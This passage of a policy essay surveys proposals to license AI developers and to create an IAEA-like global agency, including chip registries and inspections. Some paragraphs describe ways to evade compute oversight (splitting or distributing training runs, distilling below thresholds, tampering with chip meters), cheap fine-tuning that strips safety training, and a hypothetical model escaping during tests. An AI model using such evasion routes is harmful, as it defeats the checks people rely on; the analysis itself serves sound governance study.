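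The licensing clause covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. They would have to register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The clause covers more than Altman's proposal, because it includes GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. It also covers more than the scheme of Anderljung and colleagues, which leaves narrow systems to other rules.

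The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a licence. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider giving state attorneys general the power to enforce the same rules. State enforcement would provide some protection if the federal body became reluctant to act or ran short of money. The body would also report on technical progress and the economic effects of AI, including the effects on employment, which Blumenthal had described at the hearing as his biggest nightmare.

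The framework would subject the agency's staff to strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture and the "revolving door", through which officials move between a regulator and the companies it oversees. Hawley had complained about captured agencies, and the framework made protection against capture a condition of creating a new one. Stricter limits on past and future employment would make it harder to recruit the scientific expertise that Blumenthal considered essential, because in 2023 many of the people able to evaluate a frontier model worked for the companies that built them.

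The liability clause would let both the oversight body and private individuals sue a company, or otherwise hold it responsible, for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms that a court can recognise. Congress would state that Section 230 does not protect AI companies. It would also directly prohibit some harms that had already appeared, including non-consensual sexual deepfakes of real people. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* noted that the private right to sue could bring a spate of lawsuits, though it would also let citizens assert their own rights.

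The body would publish a database where consumers and researchers could look up models and read about serious incidents and failures. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about their training data and the accuracy, safety and limitations of their models. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to check performance. This partly addresses Marcus's complaint about secret training data, although the clause does not define which facts are essential.

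The remaining clauses cover matters other than the regulator. Congress would restrict exports of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and a right to human review when one is used to make an important decision about them. Companies would face strict limits on generative AI involving children.

### What the framework left undecided

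The framework does not define a "sophisticated" model. It names GPT-4 but gives neither a compute threshold nor a list of capabilities, so the developer of a slightly weaker system could not tell whether it needed a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that licensing would first require definitions of key elements. Readers could also mistake which companies needed a licence. Crowell & Moring described the body as a regulator of companies that use AI, but the licensing clause applies to companies that develop it.

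It is also unclear from the text when a developer would need its licence. The requirement for testing before release suggests that permission might come at that point, which would leave training unlicensed. The text doesn't specify whether one licence would cover everything a company makes or each model would need its own. It mentions enforcement but specifies no fines, and it does not provide for withdrawing a licence, a power that Altman and Graham had readily agreed on.

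The framework describes a new, independent body but does not specify whether it would stand alone or sit within an existing department, or how it would be funded. It sets no standard that a model must pass, so a company might satisfy the licensing clause by running a testing programme, whatever the results. It does not address preemption or models that anyone can download. On liability, it does not specify whether a victim would have to prove negligence, or whether a licence would help a company defend itself in court, a question that had been central to Scherer's plan.

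Blumenthal told a Connecticut news outlet that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, Inside Privacy reported. AGORA's copy of the framework, collected in September 2024, still lists it as proposed and not enacted.

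## The objections to a licensing agency, and the replies

Critics of the 2023 proposals disagreed about what to do instead. Some opposed licences but still wanted a new regulator, while others preferred to leave the work to existing agencies or private bodies. A good argument against licences may therefore not rule out an agency that inspects and fines developers.

### Incumbents and capture

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler argues that licences enrich the companies that hold them. He draws on his experience as chairman, from 2013 to 2017, of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcast licences originally carried conditions meant to serve the public, including competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over time the industry got those conditions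 weakened or removed but kept its exclusive rights. Those rights gave the companies economic power, which they turned into political power and used for their own benefit.

A licensing agency could come to serve the companies it regulates. This is called regulatory capture, and it need not involve corruption. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) points out that regulators in a technical field know less than the companies and find it hard not to defer to them. He also worries that a central regulator would give lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, all of whom may lose business to AI, one place to lobby for rules that slow it down. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work.

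Licensing can also favour large firms because they can best afford it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that market concentration also creates risks. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a single security flaw may affect them all, and employers who screen job applicants with the same model may all reject the same person.

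The spectrum comparison is weaker than it looks, because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place and the FCC has to exclude someone. An AI agency could license every developer that met its standard. The drug figure covers research and development, much of which companies would have to pay for even without a regulator. Altman's proposal would have exempted developers below a high threshold, and those above it were already spending tens of millions of dollars on a model.

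The objection that companies would capture the agency is harder to answer. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would limit the movement of staff between the agency and the companies, but the agency would also need its own testers to avoid relying on the companies for information. Experience with other licences is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to more licensing in health care, but also studies in which licensing improved the quality of previously unregulated health services. Companies could also capture a regulator that only issued fines, but they have more to gain from capturing one that can keep out their rivals, which is a good reason to require few licences.

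### OpenAI's changes of position

If licences protect incumbents, leading developers should want them. OpenAI supported licensing in May 2023, and Guha and colleagues note that Microsoft proposed licences for both large models and the data centres that host them. Two years later, both companies argued against requiring government approval before release. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to copy the EU's "heavy-handed prior approval" process. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that such requirements would slow innovation.

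Altman did reverse his position, but by less than that answer suggests. The licence he proposed in 2023 was for models far more powerful than those of the day, while Cruz asked about AI in general. The Democrat Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said it was not, but added that he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. He was also unenthusiastic about much milder measures. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

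In July 2026 Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before the wide release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). In early September he called the administration's voluntary review of a forthcoming model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A week later OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Such rules need not include a licence, so OpenAI was not necessarily returning to its 2023 position.

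It is difficult to infer a motive from this record. Protection from competition could explain the 2023 testimony, but not why OpenAI opposed prior approval in 2025, when it was still a leading developer. Political convenience fits better. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, in the newsletter thezvi, includes a comparison by Peter Wildeford, who observes that the discussion had moved from reining AI in to building it out, and a guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That mood lasted into 2026. The Hoover Institution notes that an executive order in June explicitly ruled out being read as authorising mandatory licensing. But Altman may also have changed his mind, as he told Schatz.

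They also cannot show how a licensing agency would have behaved, since none existed for OpenAI to capture. They do show that legislators should not rely on a developer's support for a regulator, because that support may be gone in two years. And they suggest that companies can influence officials even when there is no agency. Altman did not say what OpenAI had changed in GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot judge who persuaded whom.

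### Openly released models

Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model. The developer can't monitor most of those uses or recall the copies, so a licensing agency might never approve the release of a very capable open-weight model. Kapoor and Narayanan think that would make AI less safe. They argue that decades of experience in information security favour dealing with flaws openly, and that a diverse group of academics, companies and charities would find more problems than a few licensed developers would.

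In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) considers countries that cannot train advanced models. Only 30 countries host public cloud data centres with the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, the usual choice is to run a limited model on ordinary servers or send data to a foreign provider. Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels or suppliers beyond Western rules if Western governments restrict open models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite American limits on chip exports. Much of his other evidence concerns chip smuggling and employees who use chatbots their companies have banned. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it does not establish how many would evade restrictions on open models.

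Wheeler also expects evasion, and compares it to pirate radio. One station the FCC shut down during his time there was a laptop connected to an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He thinks "pirate AI" would be similarly easy, because open models are free and users can modify them.

The objections that licensing would stifle open models and that nobody could enforce it can both be partly true, if law-abiding developers stop publishing and others carry on. The pirate radio comparison is limited, because someone in an attic can run or modify a published model but cannot train a frontier one. A licence required only for new models above a high threshold would therefore leave most open development alone, though it would still give the regulator a veto over the most capable open releases. An American veto would achieve little if a foreign developer published an equally capable model.

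Closed models are not secure either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The method worked on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as Meta's open Llama 2. But OpenAI can change or withdraw the service that lets customers retrain its model, while Meta has no such control over copies of Llama 2.

In the United States, a developer might also claim that the Constitution protects its model as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* finds that the First Amendment may give algorithms and outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation.

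### Capable models below the threshold

Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that any fixed threshold becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. Ball expects the cost of a given capability to fall much faster, by a factor of about ten within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in two years, and far more groups might be able to build it than a regulator could supervise.

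Thresholds can also fail when training methods change. "Reasoning" models get much of their ability from a later stage of training, in which the developer rewards an already trained language model for solving problems well. Ball argues that many thresholds written before this technique would have missed such models, even though they were plainly at the frontier.

Falcon, the open model that Kapoor and Narayanan use as their example, shows how cheap training had become by 2023, but it is poor evidence that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody was proposing to license models like it. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that comes to about a sixteenth of the European threshold. GPT-4 took more than 30 times as much computation as Falcon.

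For later and more capable models, the best reply is that a threshold gives governments and companies time to prepare. A new capability usually appears first in the largest models. If a regulator discovers that one of them can find serious flaws in software, companies may have a year or two to fix those flaws before cheaper models can find them too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that licensing might provide a few years at most. Whether that delay justifies licensing depends on how governments and companies use it. A regulator can also extend the delay by designating smaller models that tests show to be dangerous, as the European Commission has the power to do.

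Other thresholds have gaps too. Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models. This would cover the companies' smaller models and internal projects but might miss a newcomer. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licences from dominant platforms, which it defined by their number of users and their sales. Guha and colleagues reply that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a developer can have a transformative model before it has a large market.

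### Government expertise

A licensing agency would need people who could write the criteria, judge applications and notice violations. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire and keep enough of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, estimates that setting up the agency and its standards would take months, if not years. *Position* (2024), a paper about technical talent in government, warns that a lack of expertise could make regulation counterproductive.

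Some of the encouraging evidence from government comes from the critics. Ball notes that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able staff despite low pay and slow recruitment, so he does not count hiring as a problem peculiar to government. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, the first in 1995. But those devices have specific uses, which makes them much easier to assess than a general-purpose model.

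Ball is more worried about funding. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on advanced chips. Both parties support the controls, yet Congress has underfunded the bureau, which relies on outdated computer systems. An AI agency might have the same problems. Congress could require developers to fund the agency through licence fees, but it would then depend on the companies it supervised.

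### The agencies that already exist

Wheeler quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Fraud is illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit it, and medical regulators already know more about medicine than a new AI agency would. Guha and colleagues fear that a single licensing body would duplicate existing regulators' work without making good use of their expertise.

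Guha and colleagues also argue that rules for AI may target the wrong thing. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had given students useful information for causing a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found very similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that better control of laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more to prevent an attack. Their comparison used early chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how much later models would help. But the argument for controlling laboratories remains sound, because an attacker still has to make the pathogen.

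Ball opposes a central regulator, but he gives one of the best reasons why existing law is not enough. Suppose criminals use an AI system to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law covered only the use of AI, the police would have to pursue each case, while the developer might have little or no duty to make its system harder to abuse. Only the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards or search its training data for tampering. Sector agencies could remain responsible for particular uses, and another body could oversee the work that only developers can do.

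### Rules that age

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the kind of approval used for medicines might suit frontier AI poorly, because the product is hard to define and some of the risks are too uncertain for anyone to assign them reliable probabilities. Guha and colleagues compare testing AI models with crash tests, which work because they imitate common accidents. A general-purpose model has many uses, so its regulator would not know which accidents to imitate.

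AI models also change after approval. Ball says developers adjust them almost weekly. At that rate, a developer might make more than 40 updates in 10.1 months, the FDA's median review time for standard drug applications in 2018. Requiring a new licence for every update could leave users waiting months for a security fix, but if updates never needed one, the original licence would soon be out of date.

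The FDA has begun to deal with the problem of updates to approved medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan for certain future updates, and the original approval then covers them, but it doesn't cover use in a new setting or on a new type of patient. An AI agency could likewise let a developer fix faults without a new review but require one if the model gained a dangerous ability. The agency would still have to decide in advance which abilities counted as dangerous and how to test for them.

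Wheeler would set standards for a product's effects and leave its design to the maker. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo needed FCC certification because it emitted a weak radio signal, but the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to build it. Wheeler wants a new federal agency to bring companies and civil society together to write such standards for AI, and to enforce them on every provider, licensed or not. These standards would probably last longer than rules about particular training methods. But they are harder to apply to rare catastrophes, because an inspector can measure a toy's signal before it goes on sale but can only estimate whether a model will contribute to a disaster.

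The law also limits how flexible an American agency can be. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the government must clearly define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Otherwise, developers could challenge the procedure the agency used to refuse or withdraw a licence.

### Competing private regulators

Ball proposes to address many of these problems by ending the government's monopoly on regulation. He builds on a 2023 paper in which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets". The government would license several private regulators in each field. Every company would have to choose one, but could switch to another that was cheaper or more efficient. Competition would give the regulators a reason to keep costs down and invent better methods, including using AI to monitor AI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers that such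 regulators would oversee.

In Ball's version, AI companies could choose whether to join. A public commission would license the private bodies after checking that they were competent and independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, audit its member companies once a year and certify those that passed. One body might specialise in open-weight models and another in small firms. Ball thinks they would adopt new technology faster than a government agency and could draw on philanthropic money. He suggests preserving their independence by making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who come from the industry.

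Ball's plan would protect certified developers from lawsuits over misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud people, the victims could not sue its developer. They could still sue if the model escaped during the company's own tests and committed the fraud itself, or if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Scherer's 2016 plan would have let victims of a certified system sue for ordinary negligence, so Ball's is better for companies and worse for victims of misuse. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to incidents that cause, for example, less than $500 million in property damage.

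The main weakness of a regulatory market is that companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Strict regulators would lose members, and the others would lower their requirements. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every company that regulator had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax.

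The threat to revoke a regulator's licence would be most credible if there were many regulators with a few members each. If most leading developers had joined the same one, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might well hesitate. The commission would also need enough expertise to tell an efficient regulator from a negligent one before an accident, and the companies could lobby it as they might lobby a central agency. Ball would make lobbying harder by giving the commission narrow powers, without broad authority to write rules.

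Companies also have the least incentive to seek certification for the worst harms, because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has less reason to value protection from lawsuits over one. A developer could decline certification, risk being sued and release its model anyway. A licensing agency could block that release.

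## The 2023 proposal for an atomic energy agency for AI

A national agency can refuse a licence to a developer at home, but it has little control over one abroad. In the spring and summer of 2023, several researchers, company heads and politicians therefore called for a global agency. Most cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agencies they proposed were quite different, and OpenAI's founders wanted powers that the IAEA does not have.

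### Who asked for an agency

Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer science researcher at Stanford, made their case in *The Economist* in April 2023, a month before Marcus testified to the Senate. *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* warned of cybercrime, election misinformation and newly designed toxins. Their central demand, which Marcus quotes in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, was a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency supported by governments, large technology companies, universities and society at large. It would look for technical solutions as well as rules. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they cited both the IAEA, which has inspection rights, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which they considered a milder example. Their agency would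 also have dealt with privacy, transparency and fairness, so it might have spent more time on research and standards than on inspections.

On 22 May, six days after the Senate hearing, Sam Altman and his fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a narrower and more powerful regulator. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) concerns future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

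The founders wanted the agency to concentrate on risks to human existence and to leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries. That would exclude much of the misinformation that worried Marcus and Reuel. The founders also did not want the agency to stop superintelligence altogether. They thought a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Their own agency would face a smaller version of the same problem, because it would have to find developers who hid their work. They hoped it could do so by tracking computing power and energy use.

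António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea at a press conference in June. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* records that he favoured an agency "inspired by" the IAEA, which he admired for its solid expertise and its regulatory functions, "even if limited", but said that only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body, according to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*. By then the possible models also included the civil aviation body and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence but does not carry out inspections, so the institution he wanted would not necessarily have been an inspectorate.

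British prime minister Rishi Sunak took a three-part plan to Washington in early June. Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* lists a summit in Britain, a global watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body linked to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Sunak was also lobbying for Britain to host the regulator, according to the title of Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*. His spokesman said the summit would gather "like-minded countries", according to Manila Bulletin's *UK to host world's first AI summit*. Such a group might agree on rules quickly, but an agency limited to those countries could not inspect any others.

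### How nuclear safeguards work

US president Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. In October 1956, 81 nations approved its statute, and the agency began in July 1957, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of the IAEA and four other arrangements for controlling dangerous technology, lists 178 member states by 2024.

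Safeguards are the agency's checks that nuclear material is not being diverted to weapons. A country first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has and where. The agency then keeps accounts of the declared material as it moves between facilities. If a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 300, it should have 400 left. If inspectors find only 390, the operator must explain the difference, which might come from a measuring error, residue in the pipes or theft.

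Accounts cannot reveal material that a country never declared, so inspectors visit power plants and research reactors, and the agency uses remote surveillance and satellite images. It also takes samples from the surroundings, because weapons materials leave distinctive traces. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the British think tank Chatham House, point out that even a tiny trace can expose secret work.

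If inspectors find a violation, the agency's staff report it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. Thirteen have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two years. The IAEA cannot punish a country or close a reactor, but the Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise military action. Each country then has to apply the sanctions itself.

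Countries accept all this partly because the agency helps its members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the wider system recognises their right to do so. A country without nuclear weapons can have reactors and technical help if it lets inspectors check that it is not building a bomb.

Iran's case shows that IAEA inspectors can check whether a country is meeting its obligations, but may depend on others to uncover a secret programme and to keep an agreement in force. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear programme. Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions and years of negotiation followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and give inspectors wider access in return for an end to the sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and imposed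 sanctions again. IAEA reports showed that Iran complied at first, but it reduced its compliance as the American sanctions grew harsher.

### Chips in place of uranium

Most plans for an atomic energy agency for AI would count the chips used to train AI systems, because the systems themselves are software and can't be weighed. Advanced chips are expensive and difficult to make, and large groups of them use a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling these chips and rated each on a scale from usable now to speculative.

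Each country would declare its advanced chips, the data centres that house them and any training runs planned above the threshold. In place of nuclear accounts, a registry would track each chip by its own number from the factory to the scrapyard. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the relevant generations, so the registry could record nearly all new chips at the factory.

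Trusted computers in known places could check that a chip had not moved by sending it coded questions and timing the replies. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that such a network would cost under $1 million over several years. Ansari expects that registries and the software version of this location check could be ready soon.

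Counting chips is in some ways easier than accounting for uranium. Chips do not change form or leave residue in pipes, so if inspectors count 45,000 at a site where the registry lists 50,000, they know that 5,000 are missing. But missing chips would be harder to find than missing uranium, because they are not radioactive and border guards could not detect them by their radiation. The agency would also have to account for chips sold before the registry began.

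Inspectors could visit data centres now, without any new technology. The agency could also demand visits at short notice, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can. An OPCW member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which may begin within 12 hours of notification. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection. Short-notice visits would suit AI because a developer can delete files or run a different program much faster than a country can dismantle a uranium plant.

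Referral to the Security Council would be the weakest step. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members and can each veto action against themselves. Russia similarly used its vetoes to protect Syria, whose rights and privileges the OPCW suspended after finding that it was still using chemical weapons. Nuclear safeguards exist mainly to stop countries without nuclear weapons from building them, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the most powerful countries.

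The bargain would also need to change. Anyone can already use many AI tools, so an offer of peaceful AI would attract few governments, though access to advanced chips might attract more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. A country without its own chip industry would have a good reason to join. Chip access would give the United States almost no reason to join, since American firms already have the chips, but the United States and China could gain reassurance about each other.

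### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

A large training run needs so many chips that inspectors could find them. The former US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to complete a run of that size. To finish in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), a developer would need about 29,000 chips.

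If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would use about 40 megawatts day and night. By Ansari's figure, that is about 270 times the average power used to train BLOOM, an earlier language model. The electricity supplier would know about such a load, and infrared images might show the heat even if nobody had declared the building. Inspectors could count the chips and compare their numbers with the registry.

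If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company would have records of how many the developer used, for how long and how they were connected. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from this kind of data, with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested the software against users who try to disguise their work. Power use alone is weak evidence of AI training, because a long climate simulation can look much the same. Ansari found no published figure for how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

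An inspector might therefore establish that 29,000 chips had worked for 100 days, but not whether they had produced, for example, a system that predicts the weather or one that breaks into computer networks. Under one proposal, the chips would regularly save snapshots of the model's weights, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched the developer's account. The method still needs research. Even if it worked, the agency would also have to test the finished model, as OpenAI's founders proposed, because a true account of the training would not show whether the model was safe.

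More efficient training would steadily weaken the test. If the computing needed for a frontier model halved every 15 months, the rate Kapoor and Narayanan gave for the cost of image classifiers, it would halve four times in five years. The developer could then train an equally capable model on about 1,800 chips in 100 days, using 2.5 megawatts. That run would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. An agency that lowered its threshold to catch it would have many more sites to inspect. Its workload would also grow because the computing used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, so more and more runs would exceed 10²⁶ operations.

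A developer could also hide a training run by dividing the work. By one calculation, the computing for BLOOM could in theory be split into 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on computers spread over several continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. In one project the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little for a monitor to notice. These models were much smaller than those at the frontier, and Ansari says it is unclear whether the method can keep pace with frontier models. If it can, inspectors might no longer be able to rely on finding a single large data centre.

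Another way around the threshold is to train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that falls below the limit. A registry and good inspections might catch the first training run but would probably miss the second.

A meter inside each chip would help by counting operations wherever the chip was. A government might open its own chips and alter the meters, but Ansari doubts that even a powerful state could do this to thousands of chips one at a time. As with nuclear safeguards, the meter could be breakable as long as tampering left evidence that an inspector could find. A secret weakness built in at the factory would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run.

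No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that enough chips would have one four years after that. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, meters would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Governments could insist on the meters while chip-making is concentrated in a few countries, which Ansari thinks might last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. These dates are rough, and the ratings come from one author's reading of published work. But the dates suggest that an agency founded soon would have to rely on visits, records and electricity meters for most of its first decade.

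### Whether software can be contained

Afina and Lewis think the nuclear model would fail because AI is mostly software with many uses. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so controlling those materials can physically prevent a country from getting one. Once an AI model exists, there is no comparable material to control, and releasing models openly makes AI even harder to contain.

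They acknowledge, however, that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers. Hatz cites a reply by Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries have verified nuclear arms control. Baker argues that if governments focus on chips, and develop the methods and institutions in time, checking compliance with an AI treaty need not be harder than the nuclear checks that have worked.

Both sides have a good case, but about different stages. An agency could plausibly detect a very large training run, but counting chips would not help it recover weights that someone had stolen or published, because weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. An agency would therefore have to act before release, and rules on securing the weights would matter as much as the chip registry. OpenAI's founders did include levels of security among the things their proposed agency could control.

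### Whether countries agree on the danger

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, raises a political objection. Countries built nuclear safeguards because they faced an urgent threat that they understood. Stewart wrote that nobody had yet established a credible way that AI could destroy the world, and that governments will not act together until they agree that a danger is real and what it is. Afina and Lewis also said in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They worried that such fears were distracting from existing harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

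The lack of agreement is a good reason to expect difficulty in creating a global agency, but a weaker reason not to prepare one. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called for nuclear regulation in December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the IAEA opened more than eleven years later. If governments wait for an AI disaster before they act and then take as long, the agency will come far too late. In November 2023 more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from advanced AI, but that is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into their data centres.

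In 1946, the danger of nuclear bombs was also widely understood, but the Soviet Union still rejected the Baruch Plan, which the United States had presented to the United Nations. The plan would have put an international organisation in control of the raw materials for bombs and all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study concludes that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

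Control through chips could easily provoke the same suspicion. Some designs would let an authority remotely slow or disable a chip if its licence expired, and the IAEA has never had a comparable power over reactors. Ansari expects many countries to refuse to depend on such a system, especially if the United States controlled it. Several governments could share control, but no one has worked out the details.

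### Whether inspection would be strong enough

In June 2023 the American Hudson Institute objected more bluntly that if the alarmists were right about AI and tried to solve the problem with an IAEA, "then we're already doomed." The agency's record partly supports this. Afina and Lewis, who also oppose the analogy, call its safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and say that the agency failed to reverse North Korea's programme. A few failures in more than 60 years may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, because a country that builds one still has reasons not to use it, but they might not be tolerable for an AI system that its own makers could not control.

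Arms control without inspectors has worked much less well. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides no formal means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Other governments learned the programme's true size only after two senior scientists defected. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need serious verification, and this comparison is the best support for their view. But the United States rejected a plan for checks on biological weapons in 2001 because it thought a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites and because it worried about commercial secrets. AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of their data centres.

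OpenAI's founders proposed an agency with more power than the IAEA. It could limit the deployment of a model, whereas the IAEA can only report what it finds. If governments gave an agency that power, the Hudson Institute's complaint would be much weaker, but the agency would be harder to create. Most countries already hesitate to admit inspectors, and few would let an international body decide what their companies may sell.

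The United States and China might find it easier to begin with an agreement between themselves. The START treaties, which reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals, let each country inspect the other's sites. Under the first treaty, inspectors stayed at certain facilities around the clock. Neither country had to trust a global body, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. But such arrangements depend on relations between the two governments. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, and the following February it suspended its part in the latest treaty over Western support for Ukraine. In larger groups where every member must agree, a single country can block changes. Russia has blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology.

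### What the analogy is good for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many conclude that no existing institution should simply be copied. Some would combine parts of several, including bodies from aviation and climate science. Hatz still defends the comparison because it can show what will not work, give people precise terms for discussing rivalry between states, and make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they are not evidence that an agency would succeed. The review also included only works that already treated nuclear history as useful for AI.

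Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must set up a national authority to work with the international inspectors and see that the country complies. An AI agency would need such partners at least as much, because private companies own most of the leading models. An international inspector can ask a government for access to a data centre, but the government needs a law that requires the company to grant it, and officials who know what to look for inside.

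## Other designs for a global body in 2023

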